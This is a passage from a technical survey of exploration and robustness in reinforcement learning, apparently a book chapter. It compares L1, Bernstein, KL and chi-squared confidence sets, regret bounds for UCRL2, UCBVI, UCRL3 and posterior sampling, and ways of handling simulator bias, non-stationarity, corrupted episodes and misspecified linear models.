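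The equivalence also gives a regret bound. If the sets contain the true model in every episode, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most H√(2T ln(1/δ)) plus the sum, over all steps taken, of the bonus and the corresponding reduction in value under the worst model in the set. A smaller bonus therefore gives a tighter bound, provided the set still contains the true model.

For an L1 set, the duality bound limits the bonus to at most ε · span(V)/2. The exact bonus can be smaller. In the earlier example with a radius of 0.6, the best model added 2.5, while the formula gives 3.0. An agent can use the formula instead of the exact bonus and keep the guarantee, but it must then cap each value at the largest reward still obtainable in the episode. Values computed with the exact bonus never exceed that limit.

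Neu and Pike-Burke compare four kinds of set. In the table, N is the number of observations, Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimate, and Γ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Set | Limit on the error | Bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, as in UCRL2 | Σ\|p − P̂\| ≤ √(S/N) | √(S/N) · span(V) | S√(H³AT) |
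| Bernstein, as in UCRL2B | (p − P̂)²/P̂ ≤ 1/N for each next state | Σ √(P̂/N) · \|V − mean of V\| | H√(SΓAT) |
| KL | KL divergence of p from P̂ ≤ S/N | √(S · Var(V)/N) | HS√(AT) |
| Chi-squared | Σ(p − P̂)²/P̂ ≤ S/N | √(S · Var(V)/N) | HS√(AT) |

Any algorithm in this setting has regret at least of order H√(SAT). The L1 bound exceeds this by a factor of √(SH), the KL and chi-squared bounds by √S, and the Bernstein bound by √Γ.

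The L1 bonus is the largest because it depends on the values of the most and least valuable states, however unlikely the agent is to reach them. The other three depend on how much the value of the next state varies. At position 2 in the river, with the values of swimming right, half the span of the values is 1.69, but the standard deviation of the next state's value is only 0.52. Without constants and logarithms, the bonus is about 3.8/√N for the L1 set, 1.2/√N for the KL and chi-squared sets, and 0.9/√N for the Bernstein set. If the river had 100 positions and the same values near position 2, the factor √S would make the KL and chi-squared bonuses about 4.5 times as large, and the L1 bonus would grow at least as much. The main term of the Bernstein bonus would stay at 0.9/√N because a stroke would still have only three outcomes.

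For KL sets, the order of the two distributions matters. The table uses the divergence of the candidate p from the estimate. Filippi and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCRL, uses the divergence of the estimate from p. For that order, Neu and Pike-Burke derive only S√(H³AT), the same bound as for L1, because their proof converts the divergence into an L1 distance, which brings back the dependence on the span. They conjecture that a sharper proof would give the Bernstein bound.

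### How UCBVI removes the factor of √S

None of the four sets reaches the lower bound when actions can lead to many states. UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) reaches it for long enough runs without using a confidence set for the transitions. Like MBIE-EB, it plans with the nominal model and adds a bonus. The bonus in its simpler version is 7HL/√N, where L = ln(5SAT/δ), so the number of states appears only inside the logarithm.

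Azar and colleagues avoid the L1 error that MBIE-EB's proof still needs by splitting the error in the agent's optimistic value function V:

(P̂ − P)V = (P̂ − P)V* + (P̂ − P)(V − V*)

Because V* is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality limits the first term on the right to about H√(L/N), with no factor of S. The other term is a product of two errors that both shrink as data accumulate. Azar and colleagues handle it by separating common next states from rare ones:

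- If N times the probability of a next state exceeds about H²L, Bernstein's inequality puts the relative error in that probability below 1/H. Together, the common next states add at most about 1/H of the expected gap between V and V* one step later. Over an episode this multiplies the total error by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72.
- The rare next states add an error of order SH²L/N. Over the whole run these errors add up to order H²S²AL², which grows only logarithmically with T.

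After K episodes, the regret is with high probability at most

20 · H^(3/2) · L · √(SAK) + 250 · H² · S² · A · L²

Since T = KH, the first term is of order H√(SAT). The factor of S has moved from the term that grows as √T to one that hardly grows with T.

A second version of UCBVI also removes a factor of √H. Its bonus uses the observed variance of the next state's value instead of the largest possible range. Over an episode, these variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H², whereas bounding each of the H variances separately by H² would give a total of H³. The regret is then of order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound for tasks whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode.

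The match holds only when T is at least H³S³A, which is 2 billion steps for 100 states, two actions and episodes of ten steps. With the constants included and δ = 0.05, the bound for the simpler version doesn't fall below T until about 900 billion steps, mostly because of the S² term. Azar and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could match the lower bound in shorter runs. Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du (2023) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that one can, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes in tasks whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

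### Average reward without L1 sets

UCBVI's proof relies on episodes of known length. Progress took longer in UCRL2's setting, which has no such episodes. Most of UCRL2's successors keep a set of models but change its shape.

UCRL2B, by Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, gives each transition probability its own confidence interval. The intervals are based on Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's, which makes them narrower for rare outcomes. UCRL2B's regret bound is of order √(DΓSAT), with an extra logarithmic factor, while UCRL2's is of order DS√(AT).

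The difference between L1 sets and intervals on individual transition probabilities is greatest for next states that an action has never led to. Suppose the agent has 3,600 observations of an action in an environment with 100 states. The L1 set has a radius of 0.20, so the optimistic model can give a probability of 0.10 to a valuable state that the action has never reached. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses an interval with an upper limit of about 0.005 for such a state. As the number of observations N grows, this limit falls as 1/N, while the L1 limit falls only as 1/√N.

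UCRL3, introduced in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, also uses an interval for each transition probability, with limits that hold at all times simultaneously. According to the paper, L1 sets have a further disadvantage when the agent doesn't know how many next states are possible. Weissman's radius depends on that number, so the agent has to assume that all S states are possible, whereas separate intervals don't require the number.

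UCRL3 also changes the planner, because many small allowances for unseen states can still add up. For each action, the planner starts with the next states it has observed and the most valuable state overall. It then adds the most valuable of the remaining states, one at a time, until those left out could contribute very little to the optimistic value. The plan is no longer fully optimistic, but the shortfall is small enough to limit the regret.

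UCRL3's regret bound replaces S and D with local quantities. The local effective support of an action is (Σ√(p(1 − p)))², where the sum runs over its next states. For a stroke with probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 it is 1.40, however long the river is. The local diameter of a state is the longest average travel time between any two states that the agent can reach from it in one step. In RiverSwim this never exceeds 6.7, while the ordinary diameter grows from 15 with 6 states to 328 with 100. The paper compares the factors that multiply √(T log(T/δ)) in the bounds for RiverSwim, without constants:

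| States | UCRL2 | UCRL2B (at T = 100) | UCRL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 39 | 30 |
| 20 | 1,736 | 149 | 95 |
| 100 | 46,394 | 775 | 408 |

These are only the leading terms. UCRL3's bound also has a term proportional to T^(1/3), which by itself exceeds T for nearly the first 3 billion steps in the 100-state river. The bound therefore helps explain the algorithm's advantage but is less useful for predicting its regret over a run of realistic length.

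Experiments give more direct evidence. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* compares UCRL3 with UCRL2, KL-UCRL and UCRL2B on RiverSwim with 6 and 25 states, on two grid worlds with 20 and 55 states, and on a randomly generated MDP with 100 states. In the grid worlds, the agent slips sideways or stays put on 30% of its moves and earns a reward only in the far corner. UCRL3 had the lowest regret in every environment, usually by a wide margin. However, UCRL3 differs from UCRL2 in the shape of its sets, in how it accounts for repeated checking and in its planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using L1 sets. UCRL2B also uses Bernstein intervals and did clearly worse than UCRL3, so the shape of the sets can't be the only reason for the gain.

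Tossou and colleagues had taken a different approach with UCRL-V, which applies a Bernstein limit to the total probability of every subset of next states. There are 2^S subsets, but the limits have a structure that lets the planner satisfy all of them by checking at most S. It can therefore still sort the states by value and assign probability starting with the highest-value state. UCRL-V also replans sooner than UCRL2, ending an episode when the proportional increases in all its counts add up to 1. This prevents many counts from nearly doubling in the same episode.

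Tossou and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(DSAT) for UCRL-V, which would match Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound up to logarithms. Other researchers don't seem to have accepted this result. The UCRL3 paper leaves UCRL-V out of its table of the best bounds, and Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, describe their algorithm as the first tractable one with optimal regret. Their bound is of order √(hSAT), where h is the span of the optimal policy's relative values. This span is at most D when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is at least as good as √(DSAT). Zhang and Ji's 2019 algorithm reached the same order, but it required an upper bound on h in advance and had no known efficient implementation. Boone and Zhang's algorithm doesn't require a bound on h, and its planning procedure can also be added to earlier algorithms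 to improve those algorithms' bounds.

### Sampling one model instead of planning over a set

Posterior sampling explores without a confidence set or a bonus. The agent starts with a prior distribution over MDPs and updates it as data arrive. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for that MDP. An action the agent has rarely tried looks good in some draws and bad in others, so the agent keeps trying it occasionally until the data show whether it is good.

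Osband and Van Roy argued in *Why Is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) that posterior sampling explores more efficiently than practical optimistic algorithms. Those algorithms use rectangular sets, so they assume that every estimate errs in the agent's favour at the same time. Suppose a journey has 100 legs, and the agent's reward estimate for each leg has an independent standard error of 0.1. The standard error of the total is then 1, because independent errors partly cancel. An optimistic algorithm that allows two standard errors on each leg adds 0.2 per leg, which puts its total 20 above the estimate. Posterior sampling draws a value for each leg at random, so its total is usually within 2 of the estimate. An optimistic algorithm could use a set that limits the total error across legs, but planning with such sets is generally intractable.

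UCBVI partly answers this argument. It adds a separate bonus for every state and action, yet its regret matches the lower bound in long runs, so posterior sampling can't improve on its worst-case regret by more than logarithmic factors. On easier problems, such as the journey, adding up separate bonuses can still cause much more exploration than necessary.

Guarantees for posterior sampling are also harder to obtain. Azar and colleagues note that the usual ones concern Bayesian regret, an average over environments drawn from the prior, so they guarantee little about any particular environment. Agrawal and Jia proved a bound for an optimistic variant that uses several draws. The corrected bound for average reward is of order DS√(AT), no better than UCRL2's, and holds only when T is at least S⁴A³.

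In experiments, the performance of posterior sampling varies widely between environments. In *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, it did very well in the two grid worlds and in RiverSwim with six states, but did worse relative to UCRL3 as the river grew longer. It performed very poorly in a random MDP with 10 states where most actions gave high rewards. Tossou and colleagues compared UCRL-V with TSDE, a version of posterior sampling for non-episodic tasks. TSDE did better on a six-state RiverSwim. It failed on a chain of 20 states where moving right succeeds only once in 25 attempts and the reward is 0.8 at the near end and 0.9 at the far end. TSDE settled at the near end and never recovered, while UCRL-V learned to reach the far end. UCRL2 avoided TSDE's mistake but was still learning when the experiment ended after nearly 17 million steps. Posterior sampling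 is therefore a strong alternative to L1 sets when the prior suits the environment, but it is unreliable when a better option is hard to find.

### Ambiguity sets fitted to the values

Petrik and Russel attribute much of robust planning's excess caution to requiring the ambiguity set to be a confidence region. A confidence region gives a guarantee for every policy under every value function, but the planner only has to guarantee the value of the policy it recommends.

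The first method keeps the L1 set but sizes it with Bayesian statistics. The planner draws many possible transition distributions from the posterior and picks the smallest radius at which the set contains enough of them. The second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), drops the confidence region. For a given value function v, it calculates the expected next value g that the true distribution reaches or exceeds with the required probability. The ambiguity set is safe for v if it contains at least one distribution with an expected value of g or less, even if it doesn't contain the true distribution.

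If the planner knew its final value function, a set with a single distribution would be enough for each state and action. But the final value function depends on the sets, so RSVF works in rounds:

1. It starts with one value function and, for each state and action, builds the smallest L1 set that is safe for it.
2. It solves the robust MDP with these sets, which produces a new value function.
3. If the sets are safe for the new function, it stops. If not, it adds the function to its list and builds the smallest sets that are safe for the whole list.

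This procedure may never finish, in which case the planner can go back to the Bayesian L1 sets wherever the test still fails. When it does finish, the reported value is, with the required probability, a lower bound on the policy's true value. That probability is Bayesian, so the guarantee depends on the prior being reasonable.

Petrik and Russell measure the gain in a test with one action and five next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the agent starts from a uniform prior and has seen each state 20 times, so the estimated value is 3. At 95% confidence, the L1 set with Weissman's radius guarantees a value of 2.28 and the Bayesian L1 set about 2.5. A guarantee for this value function alone is 2.77, which is about a third as far below the estimate as Weissman's. Across 200 simulated data sets, RSVF's guarantee exceeded the true value 5% of the time, the most a 95% guarantee allows.

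On RiverSwim, the Bayesian L1 sets gave only slightly better guarantees than Weissman's, because the uniform prior carried little information. RSVF's guarantees were much better. In a model of controlling a pest population, where the prior was informative, the Bayesian L1 sets gave clearly better guarantees than Weissman's, and RSVF's were better still. RSVF's guarantees never failed in either problem, so even its sets were larger than necessary. A likely cause is that RSVF sizes each set separately, which ignores the chance that errors in different states will cancel.

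Weighted L1 norms are a smaller change. They let the planner put tighter limits on the errors that matter more. Suppose an action has led equally often to each of 100 states in 3,600 observations. One state is worth 1, another is worth 0 and the remaining 98 are worth 0.5. The ordinary L1 set allows the expected value to fall by up to 0.055. Moving probability among the 98 middle states doesn't change the expected value, so the planner can give those states almost no weight. The sampling error then behaves as if the action had only three outcomes, and the expected value can fall by at most 0.026.

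Choosing such weights requires knowing the values beforehand, the same problem RSVF is designed to solve. Planning with weighted sets also takes longer, although Ho and colleagues' methods keep the time manageable.

### Where exploration still relies on L1

Strehl and Littman were right to prefer L1 sets to separate Hoeffding intervals, but efficient exploration no longer needs L1 sets. UCBVI has a better guarantee without using a set of transition models, and UCRL3 has both a better guarantee and much lower regret in experiments.

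The L1 distance remains useful in proofs. Azar and colleagues show that the observed variance of the next value is close to the true variance by multiplying H² by the L1 error of the transition estimates, citing Jaksch and colleagues. The resulting factor of S matters little because it affects only a term that becomes negligible in long runs.

L1 sets are also the right choice when nobody knows which value function will matter. A team may collect data before deciding on the rewards, or may want one model for evaluating any policy proposed later. Both cases require a guarantee that covers every value function, and Berend and Kontorovich's lower bound shows that the L1 error of evenly spread estimates can't shrink faster than √(S/n). An agent exploring for one known reward doesn't need that guarantee and learns faster without it.

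## Does a confidence set protect against a misspecified model?

Optimistic and robust guarantees both require the confidence set to contain the true transition model. When the data come from a simulator or another hospital, its radius shrinks as 1/√n, but the distance between the source and the real environment stays the same. Any protection against misspecification therefore disappears as data accumulate.

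### A bias of 0.2

Take the three next states from the earlier planning example, worth 10, 5 and 0. A simulator produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the simulated action is worth 6.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.2, and the real action is worth only 5.5. A planner draws n outcomes from the simulator and builds the usual 95% L1 set around the observed proportions. If those proportions match the simulator's probabilities, the planner gets these bounds:

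| Simulated outcomes | Radius | Robust lower bound | Optimistic upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 240 | 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 960 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 24,000 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

At 240 outcomes, the radius equals the bias and the lower bound equals the real value. With more outcomes, the computed lower bound exceeds the real value and approaches 6.5. Samples vary, so the change is gradual. The set excludes the real distribution about two times in three with 240 outcomes and almost always with 960.

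Suppose the planner could instead choose an action known to be worth 6.2. After about 2,660 simulated outcomes, the lower bound passes 6.2 and the robust planner switches to the action that is actually worth 5.5. With 100 outcomes, the lower bound would have been 4.95 and the planner would have chosen correctly. The extra data made the decision worse, and the planner still reports 95% confidence.

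An optimistic agent loses reward when the simulator instead undervalues the better action. Suppose the real probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that the action is worth 7.5, and the known action is worth 7.2. An agent that starts with more than about 490 simulated outcomes has an upper bound below 7.2 for the better action, so it never tries that action in the real environment.

Real data can have the same problem. In the river with weak and strong days, the radius falls to 0.30, the size of the bias, after about 106 strokes. Further strokes only shrink the set around the average.

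### Adding an allowance for bias

The simplest remedy is to add a constant to the radius. Let p̂ be the estimate, q the distribution that produced the data and p the real distribution. By the triangle inequality,

‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ ‖p − q‖₁ + ‖q − p̂‖₁

The statistical radius r covers the last term, so if the bias ‖p − q‖₁ is at most b, a set of radius r + b contains the real distribution with the stated probability. As data accumulate, r goes to zero but b stays the same.

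If the allowance b is smaller than the bias, it only delays the failure. With a bias of 0.2 and an allowance of 0.1, the set starts to exclude the real distribution when r falls below 0.1, after about 960 outcomes instead of 240.

An allowance that is too large can make the robust planner reject the better action however much data it has. In the example, the action is really worth 5.5, but with an allowance of 0.4 the planner would value it at 4.5 even with unlimited data, and would choose a known action worth 5 instead. In the five-position river, the robust planner swims only at radii below about 0.155, so with an allowance of 0.2 it never swims, even if its estimates are perfect.

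A fixed allowance for model error can make an optimistic agent explore forever. Suppose the simulator is accurate, so the action is worth 6.5, and the known action is worth 7.2. With an allowance of 0.2, the upper bound never falls below 7.5, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action and loses 0.7 each time. In UCRL2's regret proof, an allowance of b adds up to D·b to the regret at every step. The river's diameter D is 11.4, so the bound is uninformative unless b is below about 0.09.

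### Environments that change

If the environment changes, an agent can limit the bias by discarding old data. Jaksch and colleagues analyse this for an environment that changes abruptly at most ℓ − 1 times. Their version of UCRL2 restarts from scratch at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3, …

The reasoning is easiest to follow with restarts at equal intervals of (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps. The agent may lose all the available reward in an interval that contains a change, but there are at most about ℓ such intervals, so they add at most ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) to the regret. In every other interval the environment is constant, so UCRL2's ordinary regret bound applies. This bound is proportional to the square root of the interval's length, and its sum over all intervals is also of order ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3). With a million steps and ℓ = 8, the agent restarts every 2,500 steps, and at most about 2% of its steps fall in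 intervals with a change.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A log(T/δ))

Here regret compares the agent with the best policy for each stable period. The agent's average loss per step still goes to zero, but more slowly than in a constant environment, where regret grows as √T. The constants are again very large. For the five-position river with one change, the bound falls below T only after about 60 trillion steps. The agent also has to know ℓ in advance.

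Restarts don't suit an environment that drifts a little all the time, because every interval contains a change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume a limit on the total drift. Their variation budget B_p is an upper bound on the sum, over all steps, of the largest L1 change in any transition distribution. Rewards have a similar budget, B_r. The agent estimates the transitions from only the last W steps.

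Cheung and colleagues show that UCRL2 can fail with such a window and no other change. Their example has two states with two actions each. At any moment, one action in each state moves the agent to the other state and the other leaves it in place, so the agent can always cross in one step. The actions swap effects from time to time.

Suppose the window covers 4,000 steps, with a swap after every 1,000. With unlucky timing, the agent keeps choosing whichever action currently leaves it in place, and crosses only when a swap changes what that action does. Its data then contain two actions that moved it once in 1,001 attempts and two that never moved it in 999. In the estimated model, crossing takes about 1,000 steps.

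The estimate is an accurate average of what happened to the agent, so the ordinary L1 set contains that average with high probability. But the environment never matched this average. Every model in the set has a crossing time at least of order √(W/log W), although the real crossing time was always 1. UCRL2's regret bound relies on some model in the set having short travel times, so it is no longer useful.

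Cheung and colleagues' remedy is to widen the L1 set deliberately by a constant η. If the current true model is in the widened set, the optimistic planner's values have a span of at most the largest true diameter, D_max. If it isn't, the environment must have drifted by more than η within the window. That uses up part of the variation budget, so it can't happen often. The loss from such episodes is of order B_p·W/η, and the widening itself costs order D_max·η·T. Balancing these and the other terms gives

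W = 3 S^(2/3) √(AT/(B_r + B_p + 1)), η = √((B_p + 1)W/T)

and a regret of order D_max (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4), up to logarithms. For a five-state environment with two actions, a million steps, constant rewards and B_p = 3, the window is about 6,200 steps and η is about 0.16.

If the budgets stay fixed as T grows, η shrinks only as T^(−1/4). If the environment drifts at a constant rate, the budget grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound. Misspecification is therefore manageable when its total amount is bounded, but not when it accumulates at a constant rate.

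The agent doesn't have to know the budgets. Cheung and colleagues divide the run into blocks and let a bandit algorithm choose W and η for each block based on the rewards earned in earlier ones. This achieves the same order of regret, and it is one of the few methods here that learn how wide the set should be. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the longer version of the paper, treats inventory control as a problem that needs no widening, because the structure of the transitions provides another way to avoid the difficulty.

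### Corrupted episodes

Misspecification can also be rare but severe. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks in which an adversary chooses the rewards and transitions in C of the episodes, and the agent doesn't know which ones or how many. Its examples include click fraud in online advertising and patients in clinical trials who don't follow their prescriptions.

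Changing C of an action's n observations moves the estimate by at most 2C/n in L1 distance. This bound shrinks faster than the statistical radius, so the set recovers if the agent keeps trying the action. With three next states, ten corrupted observations can shift the estimate by more than the 95% radius until the action has about 42 observations. If early corruption makes a good action look bad, an optimistic agent stops choosing it, and its count stays low. Lykouris and colleagues describe optimistic algorithms as easy to manipulate for this kind of reason.

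If the agent knew the number of corrupted episodes, C, it could add 2C/n to the radius. Lykouris and colleagues show that a simple adaptation of UCBVI handles any C below √(T/(SA)) with about the same worst-case regret as without corruption. With S = 5 states, A = 2 actions and T = 1,000,000 steps, that allows about 316 corrupted episodes, ignoring factors of the episode length.

Their main algorithm adapts to an unknown C. It runs several learners in parallel, some quick to discard bad actions and others slower but harder to mislead, and the slower learners correct the faster ones. Discarding actions and then choosing at random among the rest would not be enough by itself. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this can cause regret exponential in the length of an episode, because random choices seldom reach states that require a long sequence of correct actions. Their algorithm therefore combines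 elimination with optimistic planning. Its regret is of order

(C + 1) · (√(SAT) + AS(C + S))

apart from logarithms and powers of the episode length, with a smaller bound when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

Because C multiplies √T, a few hundred corrupted episodes can make the bound several hundred times as large. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) proves a bound in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Lykouris and colleagues note that the method is computationally inefficient and that its bound scales worse with the number of states. They also say that later work by Wei and Luo has better worst-case guarantees.

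None of these bounds helps with the simulator that is always off by 0.2, because all its episodes count as corrupted in this framework and the bounds exceed the largest possible regret.

### Misspecified linear models

An environment with too many states for a table requires a model that generalises. A common model describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and assumes that transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of them. This assumption is rarely exact, so it matters whether a small error in the linear model leads to only a small loss in the resulting policy.

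Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a good representation is not always enough for sample-efficient learning. The learner has to find the only rewarding final state in a tree where each action leads left or right. Every state has a feature vector of about unit length, and any two vectors are nearly at right angles. A linear function with the rewarding state's vector as its weights therefore predicts about 1 at that state and almost 0 everywhere else.

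The small errors are enough to hide the reward. With an error of up to 0.3, about 1,230 features can describe a million final states. But any of those states could be the rewarding one without the error exceeding 0.3, so the learner has to check about half of them on average. For trees of depth H, Du and colleagues prove that the number of attempts can grow exponentially in H once the error is of order √(H/d), even if the learner knows all the transitions.

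Du and colleagues' result for transition models depends on how the error is measured. It allows each probability to be off by a small amount δ, which is an L∞ condition. With a million next states and δ = 0.3, the allowed errors sum to 300,000, far above 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two probability distributions. Du and colleagues note that when the linear model is close in total variation distance, earlier algorithms tolerate the error and learn from a polynomial number of samples. This is a reason to state misspecification in L1 terms, apart from the use of L1 in confidence sets.

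Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that a learner can avoid the exponential search by accepting a larger loss. They consider a problem with many actions whose rewards are within ε of a linear function. By testing on the order of d log log d well-chosen actions and fitting a line by least squares, the learner finds an action whose loss is at most about

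2ε(1 + √(2d))

With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this is 0.30, thirty times the model's error. The factor √d arises because the learner extrapolates from the tested actions to all the others, and the errors at the tested actions can combine. Du and colleagues' example shows that achieving a loss much below ε√d can require exponentially many tests.

In ordinary prediction, if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², so ε² isn't multiplied by d. But an agent picks the action that looks best, and the error may be largest for that action, so a small average error doesn't guarantee a good choice.

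The loss accumulates over repeated decisions. Lattimore and colleagues' regret bound after n choices includes a term of order εn√d log n, which grows at least in proportion to n. For reinforcement learning with a simulator, the loss in value is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, d = 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is 10 before constants, which equals the largest value any policy could have. They also show that LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear models, can fail under misspecification when the available actions change from one decision to the next. They correct this with a larger exploration bonus, which serves the same purpose as the bias allowance, but the agent has to know ε to compute it.

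Researchers disagree about how often features are this unhelpful. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, object that the features in the hard example are uninformative, even though they approximate the rewards. Du and colleagues had pointed out that almost any randomly chosen features make the tree hard. But people choose or train features so that they won't be random. The lower bound is therefore a reason not to judge a representation by accuracy alone, but it is a poor predictor of how a well-trained one will perform.

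Van Roy and Dong relate the question to the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the data on earlier pairs never determine the value of the next pair to a given accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) uses it to analyse optimistic learning with general function classes, and adapts its confidence region to an approximation error of at most ζ at every state and action. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the eluder dimension, but assumes only that the misspecification is locally bounded.

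### How much data a fixed radius requires

Robust MDPs with a fixed-radius ambiguity set are the standard way to handle a gap between simulator and reality. The set is centred on the simulator's true transition model, so sampling error affects only the planner's estimate of that centre. The question is how many simulated samples the planner needs to find a policy within ε of the best robust one.

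Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an upper bound for L1 sets of radius ρ, of order

S²A(2 + ρ)² / (ε²ρ²(1 − γ)⁴)

This bound grows without limit as the radius goes to zero. The problem becomes ordinary planning there, so the growth must come from the proof. For s-rectangular sets, the bound is larger by another factor of A, because the best policy may be randomized and the proof has to cover many more policies.

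*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for total variation sets. The bounds match up to logarithmic factors for small enough ε, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to S. The paper measures the radius σ in total variation, so σ = 0.1 is an L1 radius of 0.2. The table compares the requirements at γ = 0.99.

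| Ambiguity set | Order of samples required | Relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | SA/((1 − γ)²σε²) | 1/10 |
| Chi-squared, σ of about 1 | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

For total variation sets with a radius σ below about 1 − γ, robust learning needs as many samples as ordinary learning. With a larger radius, it needs fewer.

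The reason is that a total variation set compresses the values. Nature can always move probability σ to the least valuable state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest robust value is therefore at most 1 + γ[(1 − σ) · highest + σ · lowest], while the lowest is at least γ times itself. Subtracting the two gives

span ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − σ))

At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust values differ between states by at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 in ordinary planning. Estimation errors do less harm when all states have similar values. But learning is easier partly because the robust planner ignores most of what happens more than about ten steps ahead, and it would do so even if the simulator were accurate.

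Chi-squared sets are harder to learn than total variation sets because they are sensitive to rare outcomes. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.0001. In a chi-squared set with σ = 1, its worst-case probability is about 0.0101. If the disaster never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero, and every model in the set also gives it probability zero. The planner then underestimates the worst-case probability by about 0.01, a hundred times the disaster's true probability. Seeing the disaster even once takes on the order of 10,000 samples. In a total variation set, missing the disaster changes its worst-case probability by at most 0.0001.

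The same property makes total variation sets suitable when the simulator may leave out possible outcomes, since nature can still give those outcomes probability. For long-run average reward, this can make the worst case too pessimistic. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) prove in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that with any positive total variation radius, the best worst-case average reward is the same from every starting state. If the table contains a state with no way out and no reward, nature can send the agent there with a small probability at every step, so every policy has a worst-case average reward of zero, however small the radius. A planner can avoid this by ruling out impossible transitions, as in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

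Lu and colleagues also bound the samples required for average reward, under both (s,a)- and s-rectangularity. Their bound for learning a policy is of order

SA · span² / (p²ε²)

where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator and the span is that of the robust values. They list a bound for total variation sets that doesn't depend on p, but it requires stronger assumptions about how policies move through the states.

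All these results assume a given radius. They establish how much data a planner needs to solve the robust problem for that radius, but the planner can't learn from more simulated data whether the real environment lies in the set. Shi and colleagues note that researchers often pick the set by hand.

### Evidence for a radius

Real outcomes justify an allowance for simulator bias only in some cases. Suppose a planner has real data on an action and measures an L1 distance d between the observed proportions and the simulator's probabilities. If the real data have a statistical radius r, the bias is at most d + r with the stated confidence. A set of radius d + r around the simulator's probabilities therefore has the same guarantee as the set of radius r around the observed proportions. By the triangle inequality, the first set contains the second, so the planner would do better to drop the simulator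 for that action and use the real data.

An allowance is useful for actions and places without real data of their own, so it has to be justified by other evidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy for hospital A when all the data come from hospital B. If the planner can also measure how much 19 other hospitals differ from B, it can set the allowance to the largest of those differences. If nothing known beforehand distinguishes A from the other 19, the chance that A differs from B more than all of them do is at most 1 in 20. This argument fails if A is unusual, for instance because it takes the sickest patients. For a changing environment, the planner can set the allowance by comparing past periods with each other, if future changes are likely to resemble past ones.

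With 100 possible next states, measuring an L1 distance takes about twenty times as much data as estimating an average value to comparable accuracy, so testing the policy's value takes less data. If another hospital has used the policy, the planner can compare its average result with the lower bound. If the result is clearly below the bound, the radius is too small. A result above the bound is weaker evidence that the radius is large enough, because it covers only one policy at one hospital.

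Knowledge of how the environment works can justify different allowances for different actions. For example, in Petrik and colleagues' battery problem, price movements may need a large allowance, while charging may need little or none. In the river, records of the current on weak and strong days would justify an allowance of 0.30 for a stroke to the right. They would also allow the current to be added to the state description, which removes the bias instead of guarding against it.

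Actions that nobody has taken remain the hardest case. For Parikh and colleagues' retailer, a good record under the current policy doesn't justify a small radius for larger orders. Either someone has to try larger orders, or the planner has to rely on an assumption it can't test with its data.

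## Can an agent explore and guard against model error at once?

Parikh and colleagues' retailer could learn about larger orders by trying them. Optimism leads an agent to try such actions and pessimism stops it, so an agent can't apply both to the same uncertainty, but it can apply them to different ones. Suppose a robot trains in one environment and will later work in another. More training reduces its uncertainty about the training environment, but not about how the later environment will differ. The robot can therefore be optimistic about the training environment and pessimistic about that difference.

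### An ambiguity set around every candidate

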